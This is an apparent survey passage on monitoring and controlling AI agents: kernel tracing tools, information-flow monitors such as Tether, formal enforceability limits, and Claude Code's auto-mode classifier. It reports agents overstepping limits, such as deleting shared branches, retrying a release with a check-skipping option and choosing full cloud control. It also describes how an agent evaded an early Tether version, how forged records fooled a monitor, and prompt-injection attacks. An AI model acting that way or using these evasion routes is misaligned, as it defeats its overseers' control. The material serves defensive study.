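*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect the two kinds of evidence. It captures the model's prompts just before the encryption library on the user's machine encrypts them, and the responses just after the library decrypts them. It also records system calls and the start of new processes. Neither step requires changing the agent's code.

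AgentSight uses three signals to link a response to the events it caused. *Process lineage* shows whether the process descends from the agent. *Temporal proximity* shows whether the event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. *Argument matching* shows whether a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the system call.

Suppose the model asks the harness to run a script on `march.pdf`, and three events follow.

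| Event | Delay | Descends from the agent | Named in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script opens `march.pdf` | 0.2 s | yes | yes |
| The user's PDF viewer opens `march.pdf` | 0.3 s | no | yes |
| The script opens `bank-login.txt` | 4 s | yes | no |

All three signals link the first event to the response. AgentSight discards the second because it keeps only events from the agent's own processes. The user would want the third explained, and only lineage connects it to the agent. If the model has sent another response in the meantime, lineage alone can't establish which response led to the read. Zheng and colleagues claim that the signals together establish causes definitively, but they give no rule for when the signals disagree.

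After this matching, a second language model examines the joined record and explains anything suspicious. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, few enough for a person to read. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

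In another test, six coding agents worked on the same project and produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed some agents waiting for others to release files, which the agents' separate transcripts might not have revealed. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

These are individual cases, and Zheng and colleagues report neither recall nor a false positive rate, so we don't know how many harmless builds would have raised the same alarm as a detected attack. Other researchers can't easily estimate these rates from published data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes that neither AgentSight nor ActPlane came with a set of sessions pairing kernel records with application records across several kinds of attack.

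The paper calls the model's prompts and responses "intent", but they help to check authorisation rather than the agent's aim.

The time window can miss effects that come much later. If an agent writes a file that a system service runs an hour later, AgentSight doesn't collect the event, because the window has closed and the service doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling the files and connections themselves. It numbers each exchange with the model and attaches that number to whatever the agent writes. If another process later opens a labelled file, that process and its actions carry the same number.

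In their two case studies, Bao and colleagues traced such a delayed action to the exchange that caused it, and one session's misbehaviour to an instruction file that an earlier session had altered. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often a label spreads to something unrelated or fails to follow a real connection. If one labelled file affects many programs, the labels could connect nearly everything and be of little help in explaining an action. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also follows files from one process to another, but doesn't try to reconstruct the model's part in events.

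### Equivalent sensors on macOS and Windows

All the tests of guardscope, AgentSight and AgentLoupe ran on Linux, so their figures don't cover Macs or Windows PCs. macOS and Windows both have sensors that could supply similar evidence.

On macOS, a program can use Endpoint Security to authorise an event before it happens or to receive notice of it afterwards, as Apple's *Endpoint Security* explains. The program normally needs administrator rights and access to all files, because it can monitor every user. macOS 27 added a narrower version, described in Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)*, that lets a program monitor itself and its descendant processes. This version doesn't require administrator rights or TCC approval, but the developer still needs an entitlement from Apple.

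An Apple security engineer writes in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions* that Apple intends the functions mainly for agents. The monitoring program can refuse an operation by a descendant, and it can extend the deadline for a decision to give the user time to answer a prompt. This could cover the commands an agent runs and the programs those commands start. The monitoring program could record its own operations but not refuse them, so a harness that monitors itself would still perform its direct file operations without a check. A separate program that starts and monitors the harness would avoid this problem.

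Like AgentSight, the new sensor covers only one family of processes. Kevin Elliott, another Apple engineer, confirms in *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?* that these are the program's child processes and their descendants. System services never belong to that group, so the sensor would not cover a scheduled task or a deletion by a photo program that the user had opened.

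It also matters who runs the sensor. In the guardscope tests, no product under test could select or modify Tracee. If Meta built Apple's sensor into Muse, the record would again come from Meta itself.

On Windows, Sysmon records the full command line of each new process and of the process that started it, according to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*. It can also record network connections, but Microsoft's list of capabilities doesn't include ordinary file reads. If an agent's command names `bank-login.txt`, the name appears in the log, but if a script opens the file, the log may show only that the script started. Sysmon doesn't analyse or block these events.

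Sysmon also attaches a session identifier to every event. This could separate the user's actions from those of an agent in Microsoft's agent workspace, which has its own session, but not from those of a coding agent that runs in the user's session. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes linking events from Windows' built-in tracing system to an identifier for each agent action, which would supply the missing context directly. The harness would have to provide those identifiers, so their accuracy would depend on it.

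Microsoft now sells companies a version of this combined view in its security product, Defender. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) writes that Defender can link local agents' activity to process, file and network records on Windows and macOS. When Microsoft announced the feature as a preview in June 2026, Defender could also block malicious activity by Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Shteinberg gives no figures for how many of an agent's actions Defender records or how often it links an event to the wrong session.

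## Proving a policy over what commands do: the Tether monitor

A check on tool calls has the full text of a command, but the text doesn't always determine what the command will do. A kernel sensor can record what the command did, but often too late to prevent it. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities presented Tether, a monitor that first runs each command on a disposable layer over the disk. It records the effects, checks them against rules, and makes them real only if the rules allow them. The researchers also proved that the rules have certain consequences for any sequence of actions, using a program that checks every step of the proof.

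### Rules that judge one call at a time

The simplest rules depend only on the agent's proposed tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that check a tool's name and arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which calls for sending a summary of recent emails through Slack, a messaging service. Progent's policy for this task lets the agent read 20 recent emails and send Slack messages to `alice`, the user. One email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

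A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an attacker might influence those proposals, a solver, which is a program that decides questions of logic, compares the old policy $P$ with the new one $P'$. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that $P$ allows. If

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

the new policy allows nothing extra and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink.

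Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in tasks such as banking and email. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The result is good evidence that the model wrote sensible rules, but the solver's guarantee did not contribute to it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. Any bank transfer triggers one such rule, which checks whether the recipient is in the user's family and, if not, consults the user. For agents that write programs, the conditions search the program's text for things such as web addresses outside an approved list. Wang and colleagues report that hand-written rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs in their tests.

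Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use three commands to show what rules of this kind miss. A company keeps its inventory in `data/servers.csv`. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload a status report to `api.github.com`, but the inventory must not go there. The agent then proposes to:

1. upload `scratch/report.txt`;
2. copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt`;
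3. upload `scratch/report.txt` again.

The first and last commands have identical text, so a fixed policy that depends only on the call must allow both or refuse both. If it allows them, the inventory leaks, and if it refuses them, the user can't upload a harmless report. Forbidding the copy would prevent this leak, but it would also block ordinary work, which includes copying files into a scratch folder.

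Progent could in principle tighten its policy after the copy. However, its model first checks whether a call requires an update, and Shi and colleagues give writing a file as an example of a call that doesn't. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues let a condition take the whole run so far as input, so Sistla and colleagues go too far in classing it as stateless. A programmer could write a condition that searches earlier commands for a copy. But it would have to detect the copy from the commands' text, and the published conditions for code don't trace data from one place to another.

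### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control solves the report problem by giving the file a label and changing the label when the contents change. Dorothy Denning set out the standard mathematical form in 1976. Tether's benchmark policy has four levels of confidentiality:

$$\text{Public} \sqsubset \text{Internal} \sqsubset \text{Sensitive} \sqsubset \text{Secret}.$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restricted than". When a program combines data with labels $a$ and $b$, the result is labeled with their *join*, written $a \sqcup b$. The join is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both $a$ and $b$. For example, joining Public and Sensitive gives Sensitive.

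Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. The order is Trusted $\sqsubset$ Untrusted, because untrusted data needs more restrictions. If a script combines a web page labelled (Public, Untrusted) with the user's receipts, labelled (Sensitive, Trusted), the result is labelled (Sensitive, Untrusted). One policy can then keep the result on the device because it is Sensitive and stop it from overwriting a trusted settings file because it is Untrusted.

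In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues applied this idea to agents with CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as using the dual-LLM pattern that also influenced Chrome's critic. One model, shielded from untrusted text, writes a plan as a short program, and the other extracts values from that text. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the values. An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value, such as an address, but it can't reach the model that writes the plan.

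The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. In the receipts example, the total could be labeled with the receipts as its source and the user as its only permitted reader, so the policy could deny a call that would email it to a shop. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that, if it permits outgoing mail, does so regardless of what the message contains.

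CaMeL labels values in its interpreter. If the plan runs a shell script that copies one file into another, the interpreter has the command and its output but no record of the copy. Sistla and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier information flow systems for agents in general, because those systems depend on someone already knowing what each tool does.

Other designs keep a history instead of labelling files. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that connects each message, tool call and result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. One rule blocks a message to an outsider if it depends, through any number of steps, on both untrusted text and sensitive data. An opaque script appears in the graph as a single call, so the graph doesn't show which files the script combined.

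Amazon's Dogwood checks rules against a log of past events and keeps no labels on files. According to Sistla and colleagues, a Dogwood rule has to spell out each chain of copies that might lead to an upload. With $m$ kinds of copying and chains of up to $k$ steps, that takes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. Three kinds of copying and up to four steps already require $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$, and a chain of five copies would escape them all. With labels, one rule about the final file covers a chain of any length.

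### Trying a command before it counts

Tether has two parts. Isolate runs each command and works out what it did, and a policy monitor decides whether to allow it. A command goes through the following steps.

1. Isolate places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. The command runs while a tracing program records its system calls. A local proxy holds any network request before it leaves the machine.
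3. Isolate translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `upload`.
4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and the current labels, and updates the labels after each action it allows.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether copies the changes to the real disk. If not, it discards them.

This way, Tether doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary shell command will do, which is difficult. The *Kairos* proposal to hold effects in a staging area works on the same principle.

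Tether has to decide on network requests earlier, because a command may need a reply before it can continue. When a command makes a request, Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. It can't take back a forwarded request, even if it later discards the command's file changes.

To translate the system calls, Isolate tracks which files each process has read. If a process that has read one file writes to another, Isolate records a copy. If the process has read several files before writing, Isolate records that it combined them. If the process prints to the terminal, the agent sees the output, so Isolate records that the agent has read every file the process read.

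These translations deliberately overestimate data flow. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date into `b.txt`, Isolate still treats this as a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`. System calls don't show in general which bytes influenced which, so Isolate is designed to allow some false alarms to avoid missing a real flow.

The monitor keeps the agent's privilege level, a label $\sigma(r)$ for each file or network address $r$, and a label $T$ for the agent's *context*, meaning everything the agent has read so far. The main actions change the labels according to the following rules, which are slightly simplified here.

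| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Agent reads $r$ | $T$ becomes $T \sqcup \sigma(r)$ |
| Agent writes its own text to $r$ | $\sigma(r)$ becomes $\sigma(r) \sqcup T$ |
| Command copies $a$ to $b$ | $\sigma(b)$ becomes $\sigma(a)$ |
| Command combines $a$ and $b$ into $c$ | $\sigma(c)$ becomes $\sigma(a) \sqcup \sigma(b)$ |
| Command uploads $a$ | None |

### The three commands with their labels

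At the start, the inventory is labeled Sensitive and the report is labeled Public. The simplified policy has one rule, which allows an upload only if the file is labeled Public.

| Command | Action Isolate infers | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | `upload` | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over it | `copy` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
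| 3. Upload the report | `upload` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The last command fails because Sensitive $\not\sqsubseteq$ Public. The upload would also have failed if the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, because each copy would have passed on the label. A separate report made from a public template would still be Public, so the agent could upload it. The agent could also make `report.txt` safe again by copying the template over it, since a copy replaces the old contents and label.

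Copying the inventory does not change $T$, because the contents never reach the agent. Printing it would set $T$ to Sensitive, and Tether's full policy would then block any upload to an outside host, even of a public file, because the agent might include what it had read. None of the abstract actions lowers $T$, so the block would last for the rest of the session. Sistla and colleagues could add an action that lowers a label, with permission, but their policy didn't need one.

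### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. Lean uses a small core program to check each step of a proof. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so there is no separate version of the policy that might differ from the proven one.

Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language. If one rule refuses an action, adding a more permissive rule can't cancel the refusal. If a policy requires a second policy, nothing in the first can override a refusal by the second. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. These properties rule out mistakes that are easy to make in a long policy. In a harness that applies the first matching rule, for example, moving one line can change a decision.

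The researchers also proved seven statements about the policy they used in their tests, which has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. They proved, for example, that Secret data never enters the agent's context, that Sensitive data goes only to the local network or the application's own services, and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. Each statement holds for every sequence of allowed actions, however long, if its starting conditions are met.

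A proof can cover infinitely many sequences because it only has to examine one step. Take the claim that the confidentiality of the agent's context never rises above Sensitive. Let $T_n$ be its level after $n$ allowed actions, and assume that the run starts with $T_0 \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$. Suppose the claim is true after $n$ actions. Only reading a file or receiving network data can change the context's label, and the policy allows either only if the source $r$ satisfies $\sigma_n(r) \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$. The new level is

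$$T_{n+1} = T_n \sqcup \sigma_n(r).$$

Both parts are at or below Sensitive, so their join is too. The claim therefore holds after $n+1$ actions and, by induction, after any number. The full statement also requires proving that the labels follow the data through copies, which takes more work.

A language model writes the proofs. It may make mistakes, but Lean rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a counterexample, a series of allowed actions that leads to a forbidden state. A counterexample would show the policy's author which rules leave a gap.

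Progent uses its solver more narrowly, to compare sets of single calls. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check a complete set of rules before deployment, by searching for a combination of facts in which the rules would permit something forbidden. When the agent runs, a language model supplies some of those facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and the solver can't check whether the model is right. Tether gets its facts from system calls, which are a better source, but it also needs an accurate translation.

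### What the proofs assume

The theorems describe abstract actions, so they apply to the user's real files only if Isolate translates every command into those actions without leaving out a flow of data. The Linux kernel, the tracing program, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime must also work correctly. Tether's policy is small enough to verify, as Anderson required, but the rest of the monitor isn't.

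Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways. In the first, a program generated random sequences of file operations whose correct labels were known in advance. It carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. In the second, an AI agent tried to get past the monitor on ten small tasks by sending out or changing a protected file. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers fixed the gaps they found.

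The gaps were in Isolate, so proofs about the policy could not have revealed them. The final 0% is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the monitor is secure, any more than a failed attack by one of Anderson's tiger teams would. The test was also limited in scope, because a second model discarded any of the agent's proposals that fell outside the kinds of action Tether can handle.

The proofs also take the labels as given. Under the test policy, a file is Public and Trusted unless a rule says otherwise. Some rules cover well-known places where software stores credentials, but probably none would match `Documents/bank-login.txt`. The agent could then upload the user's bank details without violating the theorem about Secret data. To prevent this, someone has to know which files matter and label them before the agent starts.

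### 344 harmful runs and 1,590 benign ones

The researchers tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software engineering tasks in imitations of working online services. The agent did only the main task in the benign runs, but also pursued a hidden task, such as leaking data, in the harmful ones.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
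|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Total | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

On the same recordings, Tether caught more of the harmful runs than Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions.

The 74 false positives had three causes. In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, often while installing software. In seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. In the other 17, it read files labelled Sensitive or Secret, typically because a search tool opened every file in a folder. An agent that searched all of Documents for the word "receipt" would cause the same kind of false positive if the user had labelled `bank-login.txt` as Secret.

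Sistla and colleagues consider the refusals in the first 57 cases correct, since nobody had asked for those edits or connections. On that view, only 17 of the 1,590 runs (1.1%) were real mistakes. But a user who asks an agent to install a program probably also wants the system changes the installation needs. A better trace of the system calls wouldn't show whether the request authorises those changes. Asking the user, which the researchers suggest as an extension, would be more sensible than refusing outright.

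Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and Tether performed as it did in the tests, it would stop the harmful run and about 46 harmless ones.

#### Which runs counted

The perfect recall applies only to runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs they couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, they selected those in which every action ran in the foreground, where Isolate could trace it, and had effects the policy language can describe. This excluded runs that used a database or left a program running in the background.

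The researchers had also refined the policy on benchmark runs. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on the recordings, and the model revised them until the policy met its seven guarantees without blocking too much harmless work. SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years of similar refinement, so this is a reasonable way to write a policy. But it makes the results less informative about new tasks, and the researchers don't report a test on runs they had kept out of the process. They did set up each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of the main task alone, without information about the hidden one.

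Replaying recordings also meant that the agent couldn't react to a refusal by trying something else. The agent could do so in the ten red-team tasks, but their environment was much simpler.

#### Runs that need a judgement of content

According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require someone to judge the content of what the agent did. An agent with permission to edit a program may insert a fault. In the receipts example, it could write an incorrect total in the intended file. The reads and writes would break no rule about data flow, so a proof that the agent follows such rules offers no protection against these errors.

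Sistla and colleagues report these percentages for the *remaining* runs that they could replay faithfully, which implies runs outside the main test of 344 harmful and 1,590 benign runs. They don't say how many of these remaining runs they replayed or how many were harmful, so readers can't combine the percentages with the 344 successes to calculate how many harmful runs Tether would catch overall.

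In the same analysis, a stricter policy that refused all background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs. If these shares have the same base as the earlier ones, 35.5% and 6.4% of the runs remain unaccounted for, possibly because the base includes the runs from the main test after all. The stricter policy would also interrupt any harmless task that needed a database, and the researchers don't report how often that would happen.

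Tether is still a prototype for Linux. The tracing program slowed the experiments considerably, and so far the proxy can decrypt secure web traffic only for the imitation services in the tests. Tether checks terminal commands, so an agent that clicks a button in another application would need a different monitor.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Some policies are beyond any monitor of this kind, even one with perfect information. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that observes a single run and can only stop it is limited to *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs. $P$ is a safety property if, for every unacceptable run $x$,

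$$\exists\, \text{a finite beginning } u \text{ of } x \text{ such that no continuation of } u \text{ is in } P.$$

"Never upload a Sensitive file" is a safety property. A run violates it as soon as the upload happens, and a monitor can prevent this by stopping the agent just before the upload.

By contrast, the monitor can never declare a violation of "the agent eventually deletes its temporary copies of the receipts", because the agent might still delete them later. Promises of this kind are called *liveness properties*. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, lets the monitor detect a violation, but stopping the agent at that point doesn't delete the copies.

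Other policies compare one run with another. Michael Clarkson and Schneider called these *hyperproperties* in a 2010 paper of that name. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that secrets make no difference to what outsiders can observe. For any two acceptable runs $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{public inputs}(x) = \text{public inputs}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{public outputs}(x) = \text{public outputs}(y).$$

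Suppose an agent with access to the user's bank balance sends a shop the message "Please deliver on Tuesday." If it would have written "Wednesday" had the balance been lower, the message reveals something about the balance. Neither the message nor the record of that run shows this, because it depends on what the agent would have sent with a different balance.

Tether avoids the comparison by using labels, which apply a stricter rule. Once the agent has read the balance, Tether treats everything the agent writes as if it depended on the balance, and can refuse to send it to the shop. Refusing blocks the message that reveals something about the balance, but it also blocks the message of an agent that would have chosen Tuesday anyway, so Sistla and colleagues don't claim to enforce noninterference precisely.

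The agent's intention raises the same difficulty. An honest agent and one that would have uploaded the receipts over an open network differ only in a run that didn't take place, so a monitor of one run can't tell them apart, however strong the proofs.

#### What delaying and editing add

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can only stop a run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one, or hold actions back and release them later. They showed that these monitors, which they called *edit automata*, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

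Suppose a user allows temporary copies of the receipts only if the command that makes them also deletes them. A monitor that can only stop the command must either allow the first copy, which the command may never delete, or block it, which also stops commands that would have deleted it. A monitor that can delay changes keeps the copy in a temporary layer and applies the command's changes only if the deletion happens. A monitor that can insert actions could delete the copy if the command doesn't.

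Delaying an action works only while its effect on the outside world can be postponed. A monitor can hold back a file edit for a minute without much harm, but it can't withhold a web request from a server and also give the command the server's reply. Delay also doesn't help with a promise that has no natural end, because the monitor might have to hold the actions forever. Editing the agent's actions also doesn't reveal what the agent would have done in another run.

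Tether already has the mechanism such policies need, because it delays changes to files. But it uses the delay to find out what a command does, and it still applies its rules to each action based on what has happened so far. Sistla and colleagues therefore place it within Schneider's limit.

### When an attacker can write the history

The theory assumes that the monitor's record of the run is true. In October 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested that assumption in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They applied formal rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, without running an agent or blocking anything.

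One rule for banking flagged a transfer unless the payee had appeared earlier in the user's account data:

$$\forall p:\; \text{transfer}(p) \Rightarrow p \text{ was already a known payee}.$$

A cruder rule, which flagged any transfer without a recorded approval, raised false alarms in 44% of the benign banking runs. The rule about payees, which takes history into account, did so in 24% and still detected 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2% for the cruder rule. There were only 25 benign runs, but a larger comparison across many models also found fewer false alarms.

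It also gave an attacker something to forge. The monitor built its list of known payees from text in the run's record, and some of that text came from outside. The researchers added one line of false account data to each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. In 94% of them, the rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee and no longer fired. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs. The false line acted on the monitor, so the attacker didn't need to fool the agent's model.

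Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule so that it accepted a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. The false lines then had no effect, and the rule detected as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. The repair covers only the forgery they tested, and it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the service that answers the lookup. Without the false lines, the weak and repaired rules gave identical results, so a test that didn't deliberately attack the records would not have revealed the difference.

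Palumbo and colleagues state the corresponding assumption. Their guarantee requires the recorded events and the connections between them to be accurate. Tether is less exposed to this forgery because its labels change only through actions that Isolate infers from system calls, so text in a web page can't change a file's label from Secret to Public. An attacker would instead have to find a data flow that Isolate fails to record, or a valuable file that nobody labelled.

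## An AI model that approves or blocks actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Tether can stop an agent from uploading a confidential file, but its rules can't determine whether the user wanted the agent to delete last year's summary, because that depends on what the user asked for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to leave such decisions to the user, who had to approve commands and file changes one at a time. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In August it began making auto mode the default, and by late November new interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's product documentation.

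### Approval fatigue

People who must approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. In March, Anthropic wrote that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Attentive users would still approve most commands, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which is better evidence of whether they pay attention. Plans probably contain more to disagree with than single commands do, but the rejections show that people say no when they are given something readable.

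Many users also disable some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Many of the rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

Smaller studies had similar results. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, inadequate review by the user contributed to the damage. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31 (some reports had both problems). For example, a request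 to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Even attentive users cannot properly judge an action if the prompt tells them too little about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while the clearest presentations, such as a plan or a comparison of old and new text, are used for other kinds of decision. Showing fewer prompts helps with fatigue. Anthropic reports that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. But the remaining prompts are for actions that need to reach outside the sandbox, which are often the ones that matter.

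All this makes approval weaker evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

### From tool call to verdict

The reviewing model in auto mode is a *classifier*, a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". A tool call goes through these steps.

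1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call at once, and most allow rules let it through. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the harness lets the agent read and search files and edit those in the project folder, except for some protected files. It asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside the folder.
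3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the classifier goes over the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
5. If the second stage also decides to block, the call doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than a way around the block.
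6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide.

A separate check, the *input probe*, scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them. If something resembles a prompt injection, the probe leaves the text in place but adds a warning that the agent should treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the classifier reviews the assignment first. The sub-agent receives the assignment where a user's message would normally be, so a bad one would look fully authorised from then on. After the sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its actions, but a problem found then leads only to a warning on the sub-agent's report.

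If a user starts Claude Code in `Receipts/Summary` and the agent uses its file tool to open `Documents/bank-login.txt`, the classifier doesn't review the request. Instead, the harness prompts the user for permission, unless the user has already allowed all such reads. The classifier also doesn't review an edit that puts a wrong total in the summary. Anthropic justifies exempting project edits on the grounds that people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Unlike most software projects, however, most folders of receipts aren't under version control.

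A shell command that deletes last year's summary does reach the classifier, whose default rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The Codex sandbox would have allowed that deletion.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed everything else, for two reasons.

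The agent's own messages could mislead the classifier into a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a target was definitely its own. Without these messages, the classifier has to compare the command with what the user wrote.

Prompt injection mainly arrives through the results of tool calls. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't see the file, so the instruction can't sway the classifier, which can still block the upload because the user never asked for it. Google isolates Chrome's critic from web pages for the same reason.

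This isolation leaves the classifier with less context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and reports that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching over-eager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

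Anthropic has since restored some context. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the harness now reports to the classifier whether the project has any. It also reports whether an upload's destination is public. The classifier also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Projects often include one, so a user who downloads someone else's project may pass that person's instructions to the classifier.

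### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocked.

| Test set | Size | What the test measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real over-eager actions | 52 | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
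| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any others. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on nine misses among 52 over-eager actions from real sessions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective, since it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

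The incident log behind this work gives examples of "over-eager" behavior. When a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project), it tried to delete the copies on the shared server. An agent that had to cancel a job picked the one with the most similar name. After a safety check stopped a release, another agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In August, Anthropic added three cases that auto mode had stopped internally. In one, Claude was asked for read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

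In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

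### Eight harmful actions and 400 harmless ones

As with Tether, the share of the classifier's blocks that are false alarms depends on the *base rate*, the proportion of actions that are harmful. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 reviewed actions are harmful and that the March rates apply.

| | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 9 | about 1 | about 8,500 |
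| Both stages | about 8 | about 2 | about 400 |

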